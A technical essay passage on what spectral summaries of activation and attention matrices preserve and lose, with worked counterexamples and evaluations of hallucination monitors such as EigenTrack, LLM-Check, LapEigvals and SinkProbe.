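Most monitors keep less than the full list of singular values. For the same 50-by-4,096 matrix, keeping the ten largest values leaves a fibre of 204,790 dimensions. Keeping 22 statistics, as EigenTrack does for each window, leaves at least 204,778, and keeping a single entropy value leaves 204,799. These totals barely differ, but the added dimensions are important because they cover changes in strength and spread, the only properties the full list preserved.

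Different formulas also keep different parts of the same list. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, use two measures of how many directions a layer occupies. With $p_i$ as each eigenvalue's share of the total, they are

$$\text{hard rank} = \frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \text{soft rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

The first is better known as the participation ratio, and the second is the exponential of the spectral entropy. Both equal $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Suppose instead that one direction holds half the variance and 99 others share the rest evenly. The hard rank is then 4.0 and the soft rank is 19.9. This layer therefore has almost the same hard rank as one with four equally active directions.

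Like the entropy and the eigenvalue ratios, these two measures don't depend on the overall size of the activations. The designer may have intended this, since many models normalise activations before the next layer uses them. In a model or layer where size does carry information, a change in size is another change that the measures miss.

### One feature with two meanings

Dimension counts can feel abstract, and a counterexample makes the problem plainer. Suppose that a text activates a single feature, meaning a property that the model represents as a direction $u$ in activation space. If $a$ lists how strongly each token carries the feature, the activation matrix is

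$$H = au^{\top}$$

Then $H^{\top}H = \lVert a\rVert^2\,uu^{\top}$. This matrix multiplies $u$ by $\lVert a\rVert^2\lVert u\rVert^2$ and sends every vector perpendicular to $u$ to zero. The only nonzero singular value of $H$ is therefore $\lVert a\rVert\lVert u\rVert$, which depends on the lengths of the two vectors but not on the direction of $u$.

Suppose three tokens have strengths $a = (1, 2, 2)$, so $\lVert a\rVert = 3$. The direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for "the user agreed" and its opposite for "the user refused". The next layer has a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8) and a ReLU, which passes positive inputs through and turns negative ones into zero.

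| Direction of the feature | Meaning | Singular values | Neuron's output for the three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | The user agreed | 3 and 0 | 1, 2, 2 |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | The user refused | 3 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0.8, −0.6) | Something unrelated | 3 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The model can act on the difference between agreement and refusal, but no function of the singular values can detect it. A better classifier trained on those values would not help, because its inputs are identical in all three cases. Normalised measures such as entropy and participation ratio would also miss a tenfold increase in the feature's strength, because with only one nonzero singular value the entropy is always 0 and the participation ratio is always 1.

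Real activations contain many features at once, and it is fair to ask whether the problem survives that. Write the rest of the activations as a background matrix $B$, so that $H = B + au^{\top}$. The token-by-token matrix, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values, is

$$HH^{\top} = BB^{\top} + (Bu)a^{\top} + a(Bu)^{\top} + \lVert u\rVert^2aa^{\top}$$

The direction $u$ now affects the singular values only through its length and through $Bu$, which measures how far the feature overlaps with each token's background. Any other feature $v$ with the same length and the same overlaps gives exactly the same singular values. For 50 tokens, these are 51 conditions on a vector of 4,096 numbers, which leaves a 4,045-dimensional family of replacements for $u$.

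Two features of a trained model will rarely satisfy those conditions exactly. Their spectra will differ somewhat, and a trained classifier may be able to use the difference. But the difference comes from the features' overlap with whatever else the text contains, which changes from one text to the next, so there is little reason to expect a classifier that learned it on question answering to find the same signal in code, for example. We can't determine from the geometry alone how close a model could come to an exact match, whether by accident or under training pressure.

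### The same function with a different spectrum

The opposite error is just as easy to construct. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) defines a functional symmetry as a change to a network's parameters that leaves its output the same for every possible input. ReLU networks have a simple one. For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, and therefore

$$\frac{a_j}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w_j^{\top}x + c\,b_j) = a_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_j^{\top}x + b_j)$$

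So multiplying a neuron's input weights $w_j$ and offset $b_j$ by $c$, and dividing its output weights $a_j$ by $c$, doesn't change the network's output. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) describes these rescalings as a group that acts on each neuron of each layer separately.

The hidden activations do change. If the columns of the toy activation matrix, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), are two ReLU neurons, scaling the second by ten changes the singular values from 1.73 and 1 to 14.16 and 1.22. The spectral entropy drops from 0.56 to 0.04, and $\lambda_1/\lambda_2$ rises from 3 to 134. A monitor calibrated on the original network could easily classify this as a collapse onto one direction, although the network's outputs are identical.

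*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts both kinds of freedom in a layer with $d$ hidden neurons. The neurons can be reordered in $d!$ ways and rescaled by $d$ independent factors, each of which can take any positive value. Singular values change under rescaling but not under reordering. If the aim was a summary that depends only on what the network computes, they remove only the smaller, finite source of ambiguity.

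Scaling fails for activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which are not proportional in this way. Something close to it works in many current language models, however. Jha and Reagen give the feed-forward layer of the LLaMA models as

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}x)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ acts on only one of the two factors. Multiplying a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and dividing the matching column of $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ therefore leaves the output unchanged, whatever $\sigma$ is.

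A deployed model's weights don't change between texts, so rescaling will not cause false alarms in ordinary use. It becomes a problem when a team applies an old threshold to a retrained model or compares the spectra of two versions. Then a shift in the spectrum may reflect only a change in how scale is divided between adjacent layers.

### Experiments on representation and function

These constructions are arguably artificial, and activations and function might correspond more closely in trained networks. Several recent experiments are relevant to this possibility. Many of them study the representational similarity matrix, which contains the scalar products between the hidden activations of every pair of inputs. Its nonzero eigenvalues are the squared nonzero singular values of the activation matrix, so results about it usually apply to spectra too.

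In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyzed two-layer linear networks, which compute $W_2W_1x$. Replacing $W_1$ by $QW_1$ and $W_2$ by $W_2Q^{-1}$ gives the same output for any invertible $Q$, and irrelevant input directions add further freedom, so the hidden activations can take almost any form. For example, they chose weights that solved a classification task perfectly while the hidden activations of the items formed the outline of an elephant.

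Braun and colleagues then tried a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits. An optimiser changed the hidden activations of 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set, but the outputs behind them could shift, so the network's function was not necessarily preserved. When the researchers used only changes that preserve the function exactly, such as rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with no outgoing weights, they could still produce a similarity matrix that no longer reflected the structure of the task.

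*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* extends the theory to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Its running example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper constructs networks that compute the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices, and networks that compute different functions but have highly correlated ones. The range of possible matrices grows with the number of neurons. A set of $P$ inputs is typically affinely independent when the inputs have at least $P - 1$ dimensions. For ReLU networks probed with $P$ affinely independent inputs, $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ neurons beyond the minimum are enough to bring the correlation with any chosen reference matrix arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 50 inputs, that is 1,224 extra neurons, which is modest by current standards.

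These results establish what is possible, but both papers also give reasons why training may not produce the full range of possible solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that adding random noise to the weights of a linear network singles out solutions whose similarity matrix depends only on the training data. Noise in the inputs does not have this effect, and neither does good performance on new data. In their digit networks, the versions with rescaled, duplicated or useless neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals as weight noise increased. The later paper shows that, under certain conditions, choosing the smallest weights for a ReLU network has a similar effect. It removes unnecessary features and makes each remaining one contribute in proportion to its role in the function. Training methods that penalise large weights favour this outcome.

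This is the best argument for expecting spectra to be informative in practice, and it considerably weakens the rescaling objection. But it doesn't resolve the one-feature example. In the linear case, even the selected solutions determine the hidden activations only up to a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the singular values.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) ran a different kind of experiment, on what ordinary training produces. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, they trained small networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The two properties had equal roles in the task, each determining one output, and the networks reported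 both perfectly on inputs they had not trained on.

The researchers then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each property explained. A later paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the figures as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. A plot of the first two principal components showed two neat clusters, separated entirely by the easy property.

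For a spectral monitor, this means the leading eigenvalues may describe only part of what a network is doing. Suppose the two properties occupy perpendicular directions with exactly those shares. Deleting the hard property would reduce the output for that property to guesswork, but the leading eigenvalue's share of the total would rise only from 50% to about 53%. Deleting the easy property would also cause the loss of one output, but it would change the spectrum far more.

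Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also checked that the small component affected the network's answers. Adding or subtracting a multiple of the hard property's direction flipped the answers about that property without changing those about the easy one. Flipping answers about the hard property took much smaller changes than flipping answers about the easy one. Shifting the activations this way could alter their singular values. Mirroring the centred activations along the direction that the hard output uses would reverse the sign of that output's score and preserve every singular value.

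The size of the gap depends on training. Teaching the hard property first narrowed it, and properties that were rare in the training data explained less variance than common ones. Transformers showed similar patterns, with some differences between their components. But residual image networks represented shape more strongly than colour in one setting, even though shape was harder to learn, and small networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser slightly favoured the hard property by the end of training. So a reviewer can conclude that variance and importance can differ widely, but not that the weakly represented features are always the complicated ones.

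Counting all directions equally would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues note in the later paper that most directions in a hidden layer carry noise. In their two-output network, all but two dimensions must ultimately be irrelevant to behaviour. A score such as LLM-Check's hidden score, which averages the logarithms of all the squared singular values, gives a weak but essential direction the same weight as an irrelevant one.

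In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random data until its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains approached the maximum score of 1, then tested whether a decoder could recover the task variables. On one of the five datasets, the CKA score could come close to 1 while the decoder still did worse than on the real recordings. CKA compares the full matrices $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$ entry by entry, so it uses more information than their eigenvalues contain, but it still missed low-variance directions that carried task information.

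### What spectra do keep

A spectrum is still informative. The squared singular values add up to the sum of all squared entries in the activation matrix, so the full list gives the total energy of the activations exactly. The number of nonzero singular values gives the rank, and their relative sizes show how concentrated the activity is.

These quantities limit what the next layer can do, whatever its weights are. If the activation matrix $H$ has rank $r$, then $HW$ has rank at most $r$ for any weight matrix $W$. A text whose activations have collapsed onto three directions therefore gives the next layer at most three independent signals about its tokens, and no later weights can recover the distinctions lost in the collapse. The largest singular value sets another limit, $\lVert Hw\rVert \le \sigma_1\lVert w\rVert$. In the toy matrix, if a neuron's weights have length 1, its inputs across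 the three tokens form a vector of length between 1 and 1.73. The spectrum is enough to calculate this range for all such neurons, but not to identify which ones are near the top.

A failure that shrinks, inflates or flattens the activations should therefore show up in these numbers. For example, if a model loses track of its source text and its tokens' activations become more alike, the rank-like measures would fall. But a failure may not change them if the model represents the wrong fact as strongly as it would the right one. Hallucinations could plausibly be of either kind, which may be one reason the detection scores vary so much between datasets and models.

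There is good evidence that spectra track real properties of language models during training. In *Spectral Lens*, Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026) trained families of models with different batch sizes, the amount of text processed before each update. They sorted the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, divided them by their sum, and measured how steeply they fell over a middle range of ranks, such as the 100th to the 200th. Early in training, this slope predicted how much text each run would need to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation within a family was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for models with 36 or 48 layers and up to 3.57 billion parameters.

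The same experiments also show that realistic models can predict text equally well and still have different spectra. Runs with different batch sizes had clearly different spectra even at equal loss, while runs that differed only in random seed had similar spectra. This evidence is weaker than the rescaling argument, because models with equal loss can still compute different functions.

Jha and Reagen used spectra to study wasted capacity. They trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes, from 70 to 250 million parameters, each with eight different feed-forward widths. Doubling the width multiplied the soft rank by about 1.8 to 2.1 but the hard rank by only about 1.3 to 1.5, although the fits for the hard rank were noisy. The extra neurons mostly added directions with little variance. This is useful for understanding how a layer uses its capacity, and it doesn't require knowing what any direction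 means.

Such results are strongest for questions about quantity, and even there they depend on which layer is measured. In the 36-layer models, Liu and colleagues found the strong positive correlation only in the deepest layer they recorded. Correlations in the early and middle layers were weak or inconsistent in sign.

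## Checking attention matrices for causal masks and direction

Spectral summaries of attention matrices lose information in a different way from those of activation matrices. In most language models, a causal mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero, so the eigenvalues are just the diagonal entries. A reviewer of any monitor that uses attention should first check whether the matrix it decomposes still has those zeros.

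### Eigenvalues under a causal mask

Let $A$ be a causal attention matrix for $T$ tokens. Subtracting $\lambda I$ changes only the diagonal, so $A - \lambda I$ is still triangular. Its first row has a single nonzero entry, $A_{11} - \lambda$. The determinant is therefore that entry times the determinant of the smaller matrix left after deleting the first row and column. The smaller matrix is triangular too, and repeating the step gives

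$$\det(A - \lambda I) = \prod_{i=1}^{T}(A_{ii} - \lambda)$$

This is zero exactly when $\lambda$ equals one of the diagonal entries, so the eigenvalues of a causal attention matrix are the tokens' attention weights on themselves. The first token's weight is always 1 because that token can attend only to itself.

For a text of 100 tokens, the mask allows 5,050 weights, and the full spectrum contains only the 100 that tokens give themselves. It doesn't show where a token sends the rest of its attention. LLM-Check's log-determinant depends on the same 100 numbers. It also falls as the text gets longer, because a token at position $i$ that spreads its attention evenly gives itself a weight of only $1/i$. A head that spreads attention evenly at every position scores −2.1 on 20 tokens and −6.6 on 2,000.

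This argument depends on the matrix being triangular. It fails for encoders such as BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions, and for the symmetric matrix that Noël builds from attention. It also fails for singular values, which depend on the off-diagonal weights too. A quick test is to run a standard eigenvalue routine on a few heads and compare the output with the sorted diagonal.

### What LapEigvals measures

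The LapEigvals Laplacian $L = D - A$ is triangular as well, because $D$ is diagonal, so its eigenvalues are

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{T-i+1}\sum_{u=i}^{T}A_{ui} - A_{ii}$$

The first term is the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and all later tokens, and the second is its attention to itself. If $r_i$ is the average from later tokens alone, the formula becomes

$$\ell_i = \frac{T-i}{T-i+1}\,(r_i - A_{ii})$$

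A token's eigenvalue is positive only when later tokens attend to that token more than it attends to itself. The last token's eigenvalue is always zero.

Binkowski and colleagues originally motivated these features by a possible bottleneck between tokens, but a later paper gives a plainer interpretation. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, relate the eigenvalues to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a disproportionate share of attention while contributing little meaning. The most familiar sink is the marker at the start of a text. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives, so each LapEigvals eigenvalue is a sink score minus the token's self-attention. (The later paper's formula divides by $T - i$, which would be zero for the last token. The formula above uses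 the original paper's count, $T - i + 1$.)

The later paper also introduces SinkProbe, a detector that doesn't use the Laplacian. It sorts the sink scores of each head, keeps the largest few and trains a logistic regression on them. SinkProbe had the best AUROC of the methods compared in 23 of the 28 combinations of four models and seven datasets. The margins over LapEigvals were often small. With Llama-3.1-8B, SinkProbe scored 0.890 against 0.878 on HaluEval and 0.789 against 0.787 on NQ-Open, where the standard deviation across test folds was nearly 0.03. Even a tie would mean that a detector built from column averages does about as well as one built from eigenvalues. There is little sign that graph theory explains why the feature works, though it may have suggested the feature.

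The first token is usually the strongest sink, but its self-attention is always 1, so subtracting self-attention means its eigenvalue can never be positive. Consider a head with 200 tokens in which every token after the first gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 evenly among the tokens from the second up to itself. The first token's sink score is 0.90, the largest of all 200, but its eigenvalue is −0.0995, the smallest. A monitor that keeps the 100 largest eigenvalues would drop the first token, whereas SinkProbe would rank it first. LapEigvals can still register this kind of sink indirectly, because the other tokens have less attention left for themselves.

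The same caution applies to LLM-Check. In the SinkProbe paper, Binkowski and colleagues argue that strong sinks lower the log-determinant by drawing weight away from the diagonal. They are right, but attention spread thinly over many tokens also lowers it, so a low value does not identify a sink.

### A sink's effect depends on its value vector

Attention weights are only half of what a head computes. Besides a query and a key, each token has a value vector, which holds the content that other tokens can take from it. The head's output for token $u$ is the weighted sum

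$$O_u = \sum_{i=1}^{u} A_{ui}V_i$$

and the layer adds this output, after a further linear step, to the token's hidden activations. The matrix $A$ depends only on the queries, the keys and the mask. No attention spectrum, and no other function of the attention matrix, contains the value vectors.

This omission is serious for sinks. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the triangle inequality to show that the output's length is at most the weighted average of the value vectors' lengths. If a token sends most of its attention to a sink with a tiny value vector, the head adds almost nothing, and the hidden activations pass through nearly unchanged. This seems to be common. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that the value vector at the sink is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than others in the same head. It also tends to point slightly away from them.

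Direction matters along with length. Suppose, in one dimension, that a token gives weight 0.8 to a sink and 0.2 to ordinary tokens whose values are all 1:

| Value of the sink | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.8 |

The attention weights are the same in every row. In the first row the sink completely cancels the other tokens, and giving it more attention would make the output longer again, up to a length of 0.25. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds this pattern in trained models: the output is shortest when the sink's share of the attention is well below 1. The sink's value vector affected the output even though it was short. When the researchers set the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the outputs of heads that had produced almost no output turned towards the direction of ordinary tokens' values.

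SinkProbe's own analysis also supports this, though less firmly. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that their classifier relies mostly on sinks with long value vectors, which can dominate a head's output. Their evidence is that, in Llama-3.2-3B, the layers the classifier weights most tend to be those where the length of the attention output differs most between hallucinated and correct answers. Some layers don't fit this pattern, and Binkowski and colleagues say that it does not establish a cause.

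If they are right, the classifier must be learning which heads usually have active sinks, because it has no access to the value vectors. It would then miss a text in which a normally harmless sink has a large value vector, unless the attention weights also changed.

### Two heads with the same features

Even with the value vectors fixed, two heads can route information differently and produce the same features. Take these causal attention matrices for four tokens:

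$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.2 & 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The last token attends mainly to token 2 in $A$ and to token 1 in $B$. If those tokens are two people's names and the head copies a name into the next word, it copies mainly the second name under $A$ and the first under $B$. Switching from $A$ to $B$ changes the last token's output by $0.2(V_1 - V_2)$, and the size of this change is limited only by how far apart the two value vectors are.

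The diagonals are identical, and so are the column sums: 2.1, 1.1, 0.5 and 0.3. The table lists what different monitors would compute.

| Feature | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 |
| Log-determinant divided by 4 | −0.703 | −0.703 |
| Average attention received, tokens 1 to 4 | 0.525, 0.367, 0.250, 0.300 | 0.525, 0.367, 0.250, 0.300 |
| LapEigvals eigenvalues, sorted | 0, −0.133, −0.150, −0.475 | 0, −0.133, −0.150, −0.475 |
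| Eigenvalues of the symmetric Laplacian | 0, 0.376, 0.600, 0.824 | 0, 0.376, 0.600, 0.824 |
| Singular values | 1.278, 0.592, 0.355, 0.223 | 1.277, 0.614, 0.286, 0.268 |

The symmetric Laplacian, which Noël uses for the Fiedler value, has the same eigenvalues for both graphs for a different reason. Once we ignore edge directions and diagonal weights, swapping tokens 1 and 2 turns one graph into the other. This is a coincidence of these particular numbers, and most pairs built the same way would have different Fiedler values.

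Only the singular values differ, and only slightly. For both heads, their squares add up to 2.16 and their product, which equals the determinant, is 0.06. A monitor that kept only the largest singular value would have to distinguish 1.278 from 1.277. The full list would separate the two heads if differences of a few hundredths exceed the ordinary variation between texts.

A second pair of heads counts against the original rationale for LapEigvals. In the first head, tokens 1 and 2 attend only to themselves, token 3 attends equally to itself and token 1, and token 4 attends equally to itself and token 2. The graph therefore has two disconnected pieces, one with tokens 1 and 3 and the other with tokens 2 and 4. In the second head, tokens 1 and 2 are unchanged, but tokens 3 and 4 each put 0.5 of their attention on themselves and 0.25 on each of tokens 1 and 2, which connects the graph. If we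 treat the missing edges as very small positive weights, as softmax would produce, both heads have the LapEigvals eigenvalues 0, −0.25, −0.5 and −0.625. The method therefore cannot detect the simplest kind of bottleneck. The Fiedler value can, because it is zero for the first head and 0.25 for the second.

### How many changes go unnoticed

To get from $A$ to $B$, token 3 shifts 0.2 of its attention from token 1 to token 2, and token 4 shifts 0.2 from token 2 to token 1. This kind of exchange is possible between any two rows whose tokens can both attend to the same two earlier tokens.

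To count the independent exchanges for $T$ tokens, start with the entries below the diagonal, of which there are $T(T-1)/2$. If the diagonal stays the same, the row sums impose $T-1$ conditions, one for each token after the first. The column sums impose another $T-1$, since the last column has no entries below the diagonal. One of these conditions is redundant, because the rows and the columns add up to the same total. The number of free directions is therefore

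$$\frac{T(T-1)}{2} - (2T-3) = \frac{(T-2)(T-3)}{2}$$

With three tokens, no freedom remains. With four, one direction remains, the one from $A$ to $B$, and with 100 tokens, 4,753 remain. Softmax makes every permitted weight positive, so a head's attention matrix can move at least a little way in each of these directions before an entry reaches zero.

Those 4,753 directions preserve all of the eigenvalues of $A$, the log-determinant, the sink scores and the LapEigvals features. A monitor that uses fewer of these features leaves slightly more directions free. There are 4,851 if it uses only the eigenvalues of $A$ or only the LapEigvals eigenvalues. This is consistent with the accuracy results, where the choice of matrix mattered more than the number of eigenvalues.

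For texts of up to 128 tokens, a head with queries and keys of length 128 could in principle produce any of these matrices. In a trained model, the queries and keys are computed from the text with fixed weights, so the head can produce a narrower range of matrices. A change in an early layer would also alter the hidden activations, and therefore the attention, in later layers, where a monitor that covers the whole model might detect it. A change in the last layer could not be detected this way because no attention is computed after it.

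### Singular values and the direction of attention

Singular values escape the collision between $A$ and $B$, but they have a blind spot of their own. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, ask whether spectral features can detect which way information flows. They first divide each column of the attention matrix by the square root of its sum, which gives a matrix $M$ whose largest singular value is always 1. They then split $M$ into two parts:

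$$M_{\text{sym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M + M^{\top}), \qquad M_{\text{asym}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(M - M^{\top})$$

Transposing $M$ reverses every edge of the graph. It leaves the symmetric part $M_{\text{sym}}$ unchanged and flips the sign of the antisymmetric part. By their theorem, any function of the singular values of $M$, or of the eigenvalues of $M_{\text{sym}}$, has the same value for $M$ and $M^{\top}$. The singular values don't change because, for a square matrix, their squares are the eigenvalues of both $MM^{\top}$ and $M^{\top}M$, and transposing $M$ swaps these two products.

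A head without a causal mask provides an example. Let three tokens have the weights

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0.8 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each token attends mainly to the next one, and the last attends mainly to the first. In the transpose, each token attends mainly to the previous one. Both are valid attention matrices, and the normalisation leaves them unchanged because their columns sum to 1. Both have singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.7, so a monitor that uses only singular values cannot tell them apart.

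Dahlem and colleagues also limit how well any other score could do. Suppose that a score $F$ changes by at most $K$ times the distance between two matrices, where distance means the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries. Then

$$|F(M) - F(M^{\top})| \le 2K\lVert M_{\text{asym}}\rVert_F$$

This limit holds because the distance between $M$ and $M^{\top}$ is $2\lVert M_{\text{asym}}\rVert_F$. In the three-token example with $K = 1$, the limit is 1.71. A score can reach it by multiplying the matrix entry by entry with the template $M - M^{\top}$, summing the products and dividing by the template's Frobenius norm. So only a signed feature can recover the direction, and even a signed feature can't recover much if the matrix is nearly symmetric.

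To measure how much asymmetry there is, they define the coefficient

$$G = \frac{\lVert M_{\text{asym}}\rVert_F}{\lVert M\rVert_F}$$

apart from a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero. $G$ is zero for a symmetric matrix and 0.61 for the example above. It is also 0.61 for the transpose, since a norm ignores signs. As Dahlem and colleagues say, $G$ measures the amount of asymmetry without revealing its direction.

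### Whether the theorem matters for causal models

In a model with a causal mask, information can flow only from earlier tokens to later ones. Transposing a causal attention matrix would reverse this, so that tokens attended to the future. A matrix and its transpose, which are indistinguishable by the theorem, therefore can't both occur unless every token attends only to itself, in which case the two are equal.

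A monitor that ignores token order can still use row sums to distinguish a causal attention matrix from its transpose. Listing the tokens in reverse makes the transpose lower triangular again, but its rows are the columns of the original matrix. Those columns all sum to 1 only when each token attends solely to itself.

Symmetrising a causal matrix loses no information either. Each entry below the diagonal of $\frac{1}{2}(A + A^{\top})$ is half the corresponding entry of $A$, and the diagonal is unchanged, so doubling the entries below the diagonal and setting those above it to zero recovers $A$. Noël's features lose information in later steps.

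The mask also changes what $G$ means. Below the diagonal, each entry of $M_{\text{asym}}$ is half the entry of $M$, and above it the same number appears with a minus sign. Therefore

$$G = \sqrt{\frac{p}{2}}$$

where $p$ is the share of the squared entries of $M$ that lies off the diagonal. In a causal model, $G$ only reflects how much attention tokens give to others rather than to themselves, and it cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Dahlem and colleagues report values of about 0.5 to 0.65 for Pythia, a family of open models, which corresponds to a $p$ between 0.50 and 0.85.

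Sinks also raise $G$. If every token after the first gives the first token a weight of at least $c$, then $G$ for the attention matrix itself is at least $c/2$, however long the text. This may help explain why $G$ was a weak detector of hallucinations in most of their tests.

Neither $G$ nor the singular values of the normalised matrix distinguish $A$ from $B$ in the four-token collision. For both, $G$ is 0.35 and the normalised singular values are 1, 0.62, 0.49 and 0.33. The exact match of the singular values is again a coincidence of the chosen weights, but $G$ matches because moving from $A$ to $B$ only exchanges entries within a column, so the squared weights in each column have the same sum.

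Dahlem and colleagues show that the quantities a transpose leaves unchanged together determine everything about an attention matrix except its direction. As they acknowledge, singular values are only a small part of this set. Singular values also don't show which earlier token a later one draws on, which matters more than direction for a causal model, and the theorem does not address this loss.

Dahlem and colleagues list LLM-Check, EigenTrack and LapEigvals among the monitors that their theorem covers. This is right for LLM-Check's attention score, because a matrix and its transpose have the same determinant. EigenTrack decomposes hidden activations, and Dahlem and colleagues add that their theorem implies nothing about the direction of attention in that case.

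Their proof concerns a Laplacian whose eigenvalues are $1 \pm \sigma_i$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $M$. It does not cover LapEigvals, which builds a different matrix from column sums, and a transpose turns column sums into row sums. For $A$ above, the LapEigvals eigenvalues are 0, −0.133, −0.150 and −0.475. The columns of $A^{\top}$ all sum to 1 and have one, two, three and four nonzero entries, so the averages over those entries are 1, 0.5, 0.333 and 0.25. Subtracting the diagonal and sorting gives eigenvalues of 0, 0, −0.050 and −0.067 for $A^{\top}$.

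So LapEigvals can distinguish this matrix from its transpose, contrary to the claim. This has little practical use because no causal model produces the transpose.

### Directed graphs and their reverses

Where no mask applies, reversal is a very common source of collisions. It changes neither the singular values nor the eigenvalues, the latter because $\det(M - \lambda I) = \det(M^{\top} - \lambda I)$. Every directed graph therefore has the same spectrum as its reverse. This matters because the reverse is almost never the same graph with its nodes renumbered.

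A counting argument shows why. Take $n$ nodes and toss a fair coin for each of the $n(n-1)$ possible directed edges. For a given renumbering to turn the graph into its reverse, each possible edge must agree with the one that the renumbering and reversal map it to. At most $n$ possible edges map to themselves. The others fall into groups of two or more that must agree, which requires at least $n(n-2)/2$ independent coincidences. Since there are $n!$ renumberings,

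$$\Pr(\text{the graph is its own reverse after renumbering}) \le n!\;2^{-n(n-2)/2}$$

For 10 nodes the bound is about 3 in a million, and for 20 nodes it is below $10^{-35}$. Nearly every directed graph of even modest size therefore shares its spectrum with at least one graph that differs by more than the numbering of its nodes. In an encoder, the reversed head has the same spectrum as the original but connects the tokens differently, even if their numbering is ignored.

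Reversing the edges of an undirected graph leaves it unchanged, so reversal can't produce a different graph with the same spectrum. *Almost all graphs have no cospectral mates with height relative small* (Zhao, 2026) studies undirected graphs, where two different graphs can share a spectrum only if a less obvious transformation connects them.

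## How often different graphs share a spectrum

Different graphs with the same spectrum are harder to find among undirected, unweighted graphs. In 1956 the chemists Günthard and Primas asked whether eigenvalues identify such a graph, and a counterexample appeared a year later. Mathematicians still only partly know how common these counterexamples are. Here, two graphs are the same if renumbering the nodes of one gives the other, and a graph's partner is a different graph with the same spectrum.

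### The smallest collision

MathWorld's *Determined by Spectrum* lists two five-node graphs as the smallest pair that share a spectrum. In the first, one node is linked to the other four, which makes a star. In the second, four nodes form a ring and the fifth has no links. Both adjacency matrices have the eigenvalues −2, 0, 0, 0 and 2, although only the star is connected.

The star and the ring belong to a larger family of graphs. If each of $a$ nodes is linked to each of $b$ others, and there are no other links, the only nonzero eigenvalues are $\sqrt{ab}$ and $-\sqrt{ab}$. These depend only on the product $ab$, which is 4 for both the star ($a = 1$, $b = 4$) and the ring ($a = b = 2$).

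A star looks like an attention sink, so the family is relevant to monitors that keep only the links above some threshold. With 101 tokens, a head in which 100 tokens attend to one sink has the eigenvalues 10, −10 and 99 zeros. A head in which each of ten tokens attends to the same ten others, while the remaining 81 attend only to themselves, has the same eigenvalues. With 102 tokens, the star has 101 outer nodes, and because 101 is prime, no other graph shares its spectrum. Whether a sink can be identified from the spectrum can therefore depend on whether the number of outer nodes is prime.

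### What the eigenvalues fix

The adjacency spectrum does fix some properties of a graph, and the reason is that powers of the adjacency matrix count walks. Entry $(i, j)$ of $A^{\ell}$ is the number of ways to get from node $i$ to node $j$ in $\ell$ steps along edges. The diagonal entries therefore count closed walks, which end where they began, and their sum is $\sum_i\lambda_i^{\ell}$. Two cases have a simple meaning:

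$$\sum_i\lambda_i^2 = 2e, \qquad \sum_i\lambda_i^3 = 6t$$

where $e$ is the number of edges and $t$ the number of triangles. A closed walk of two steps goes along an edge and back, and it can start at either end. A triangle gives six closed walks of three steps, from three starting points in two directions.

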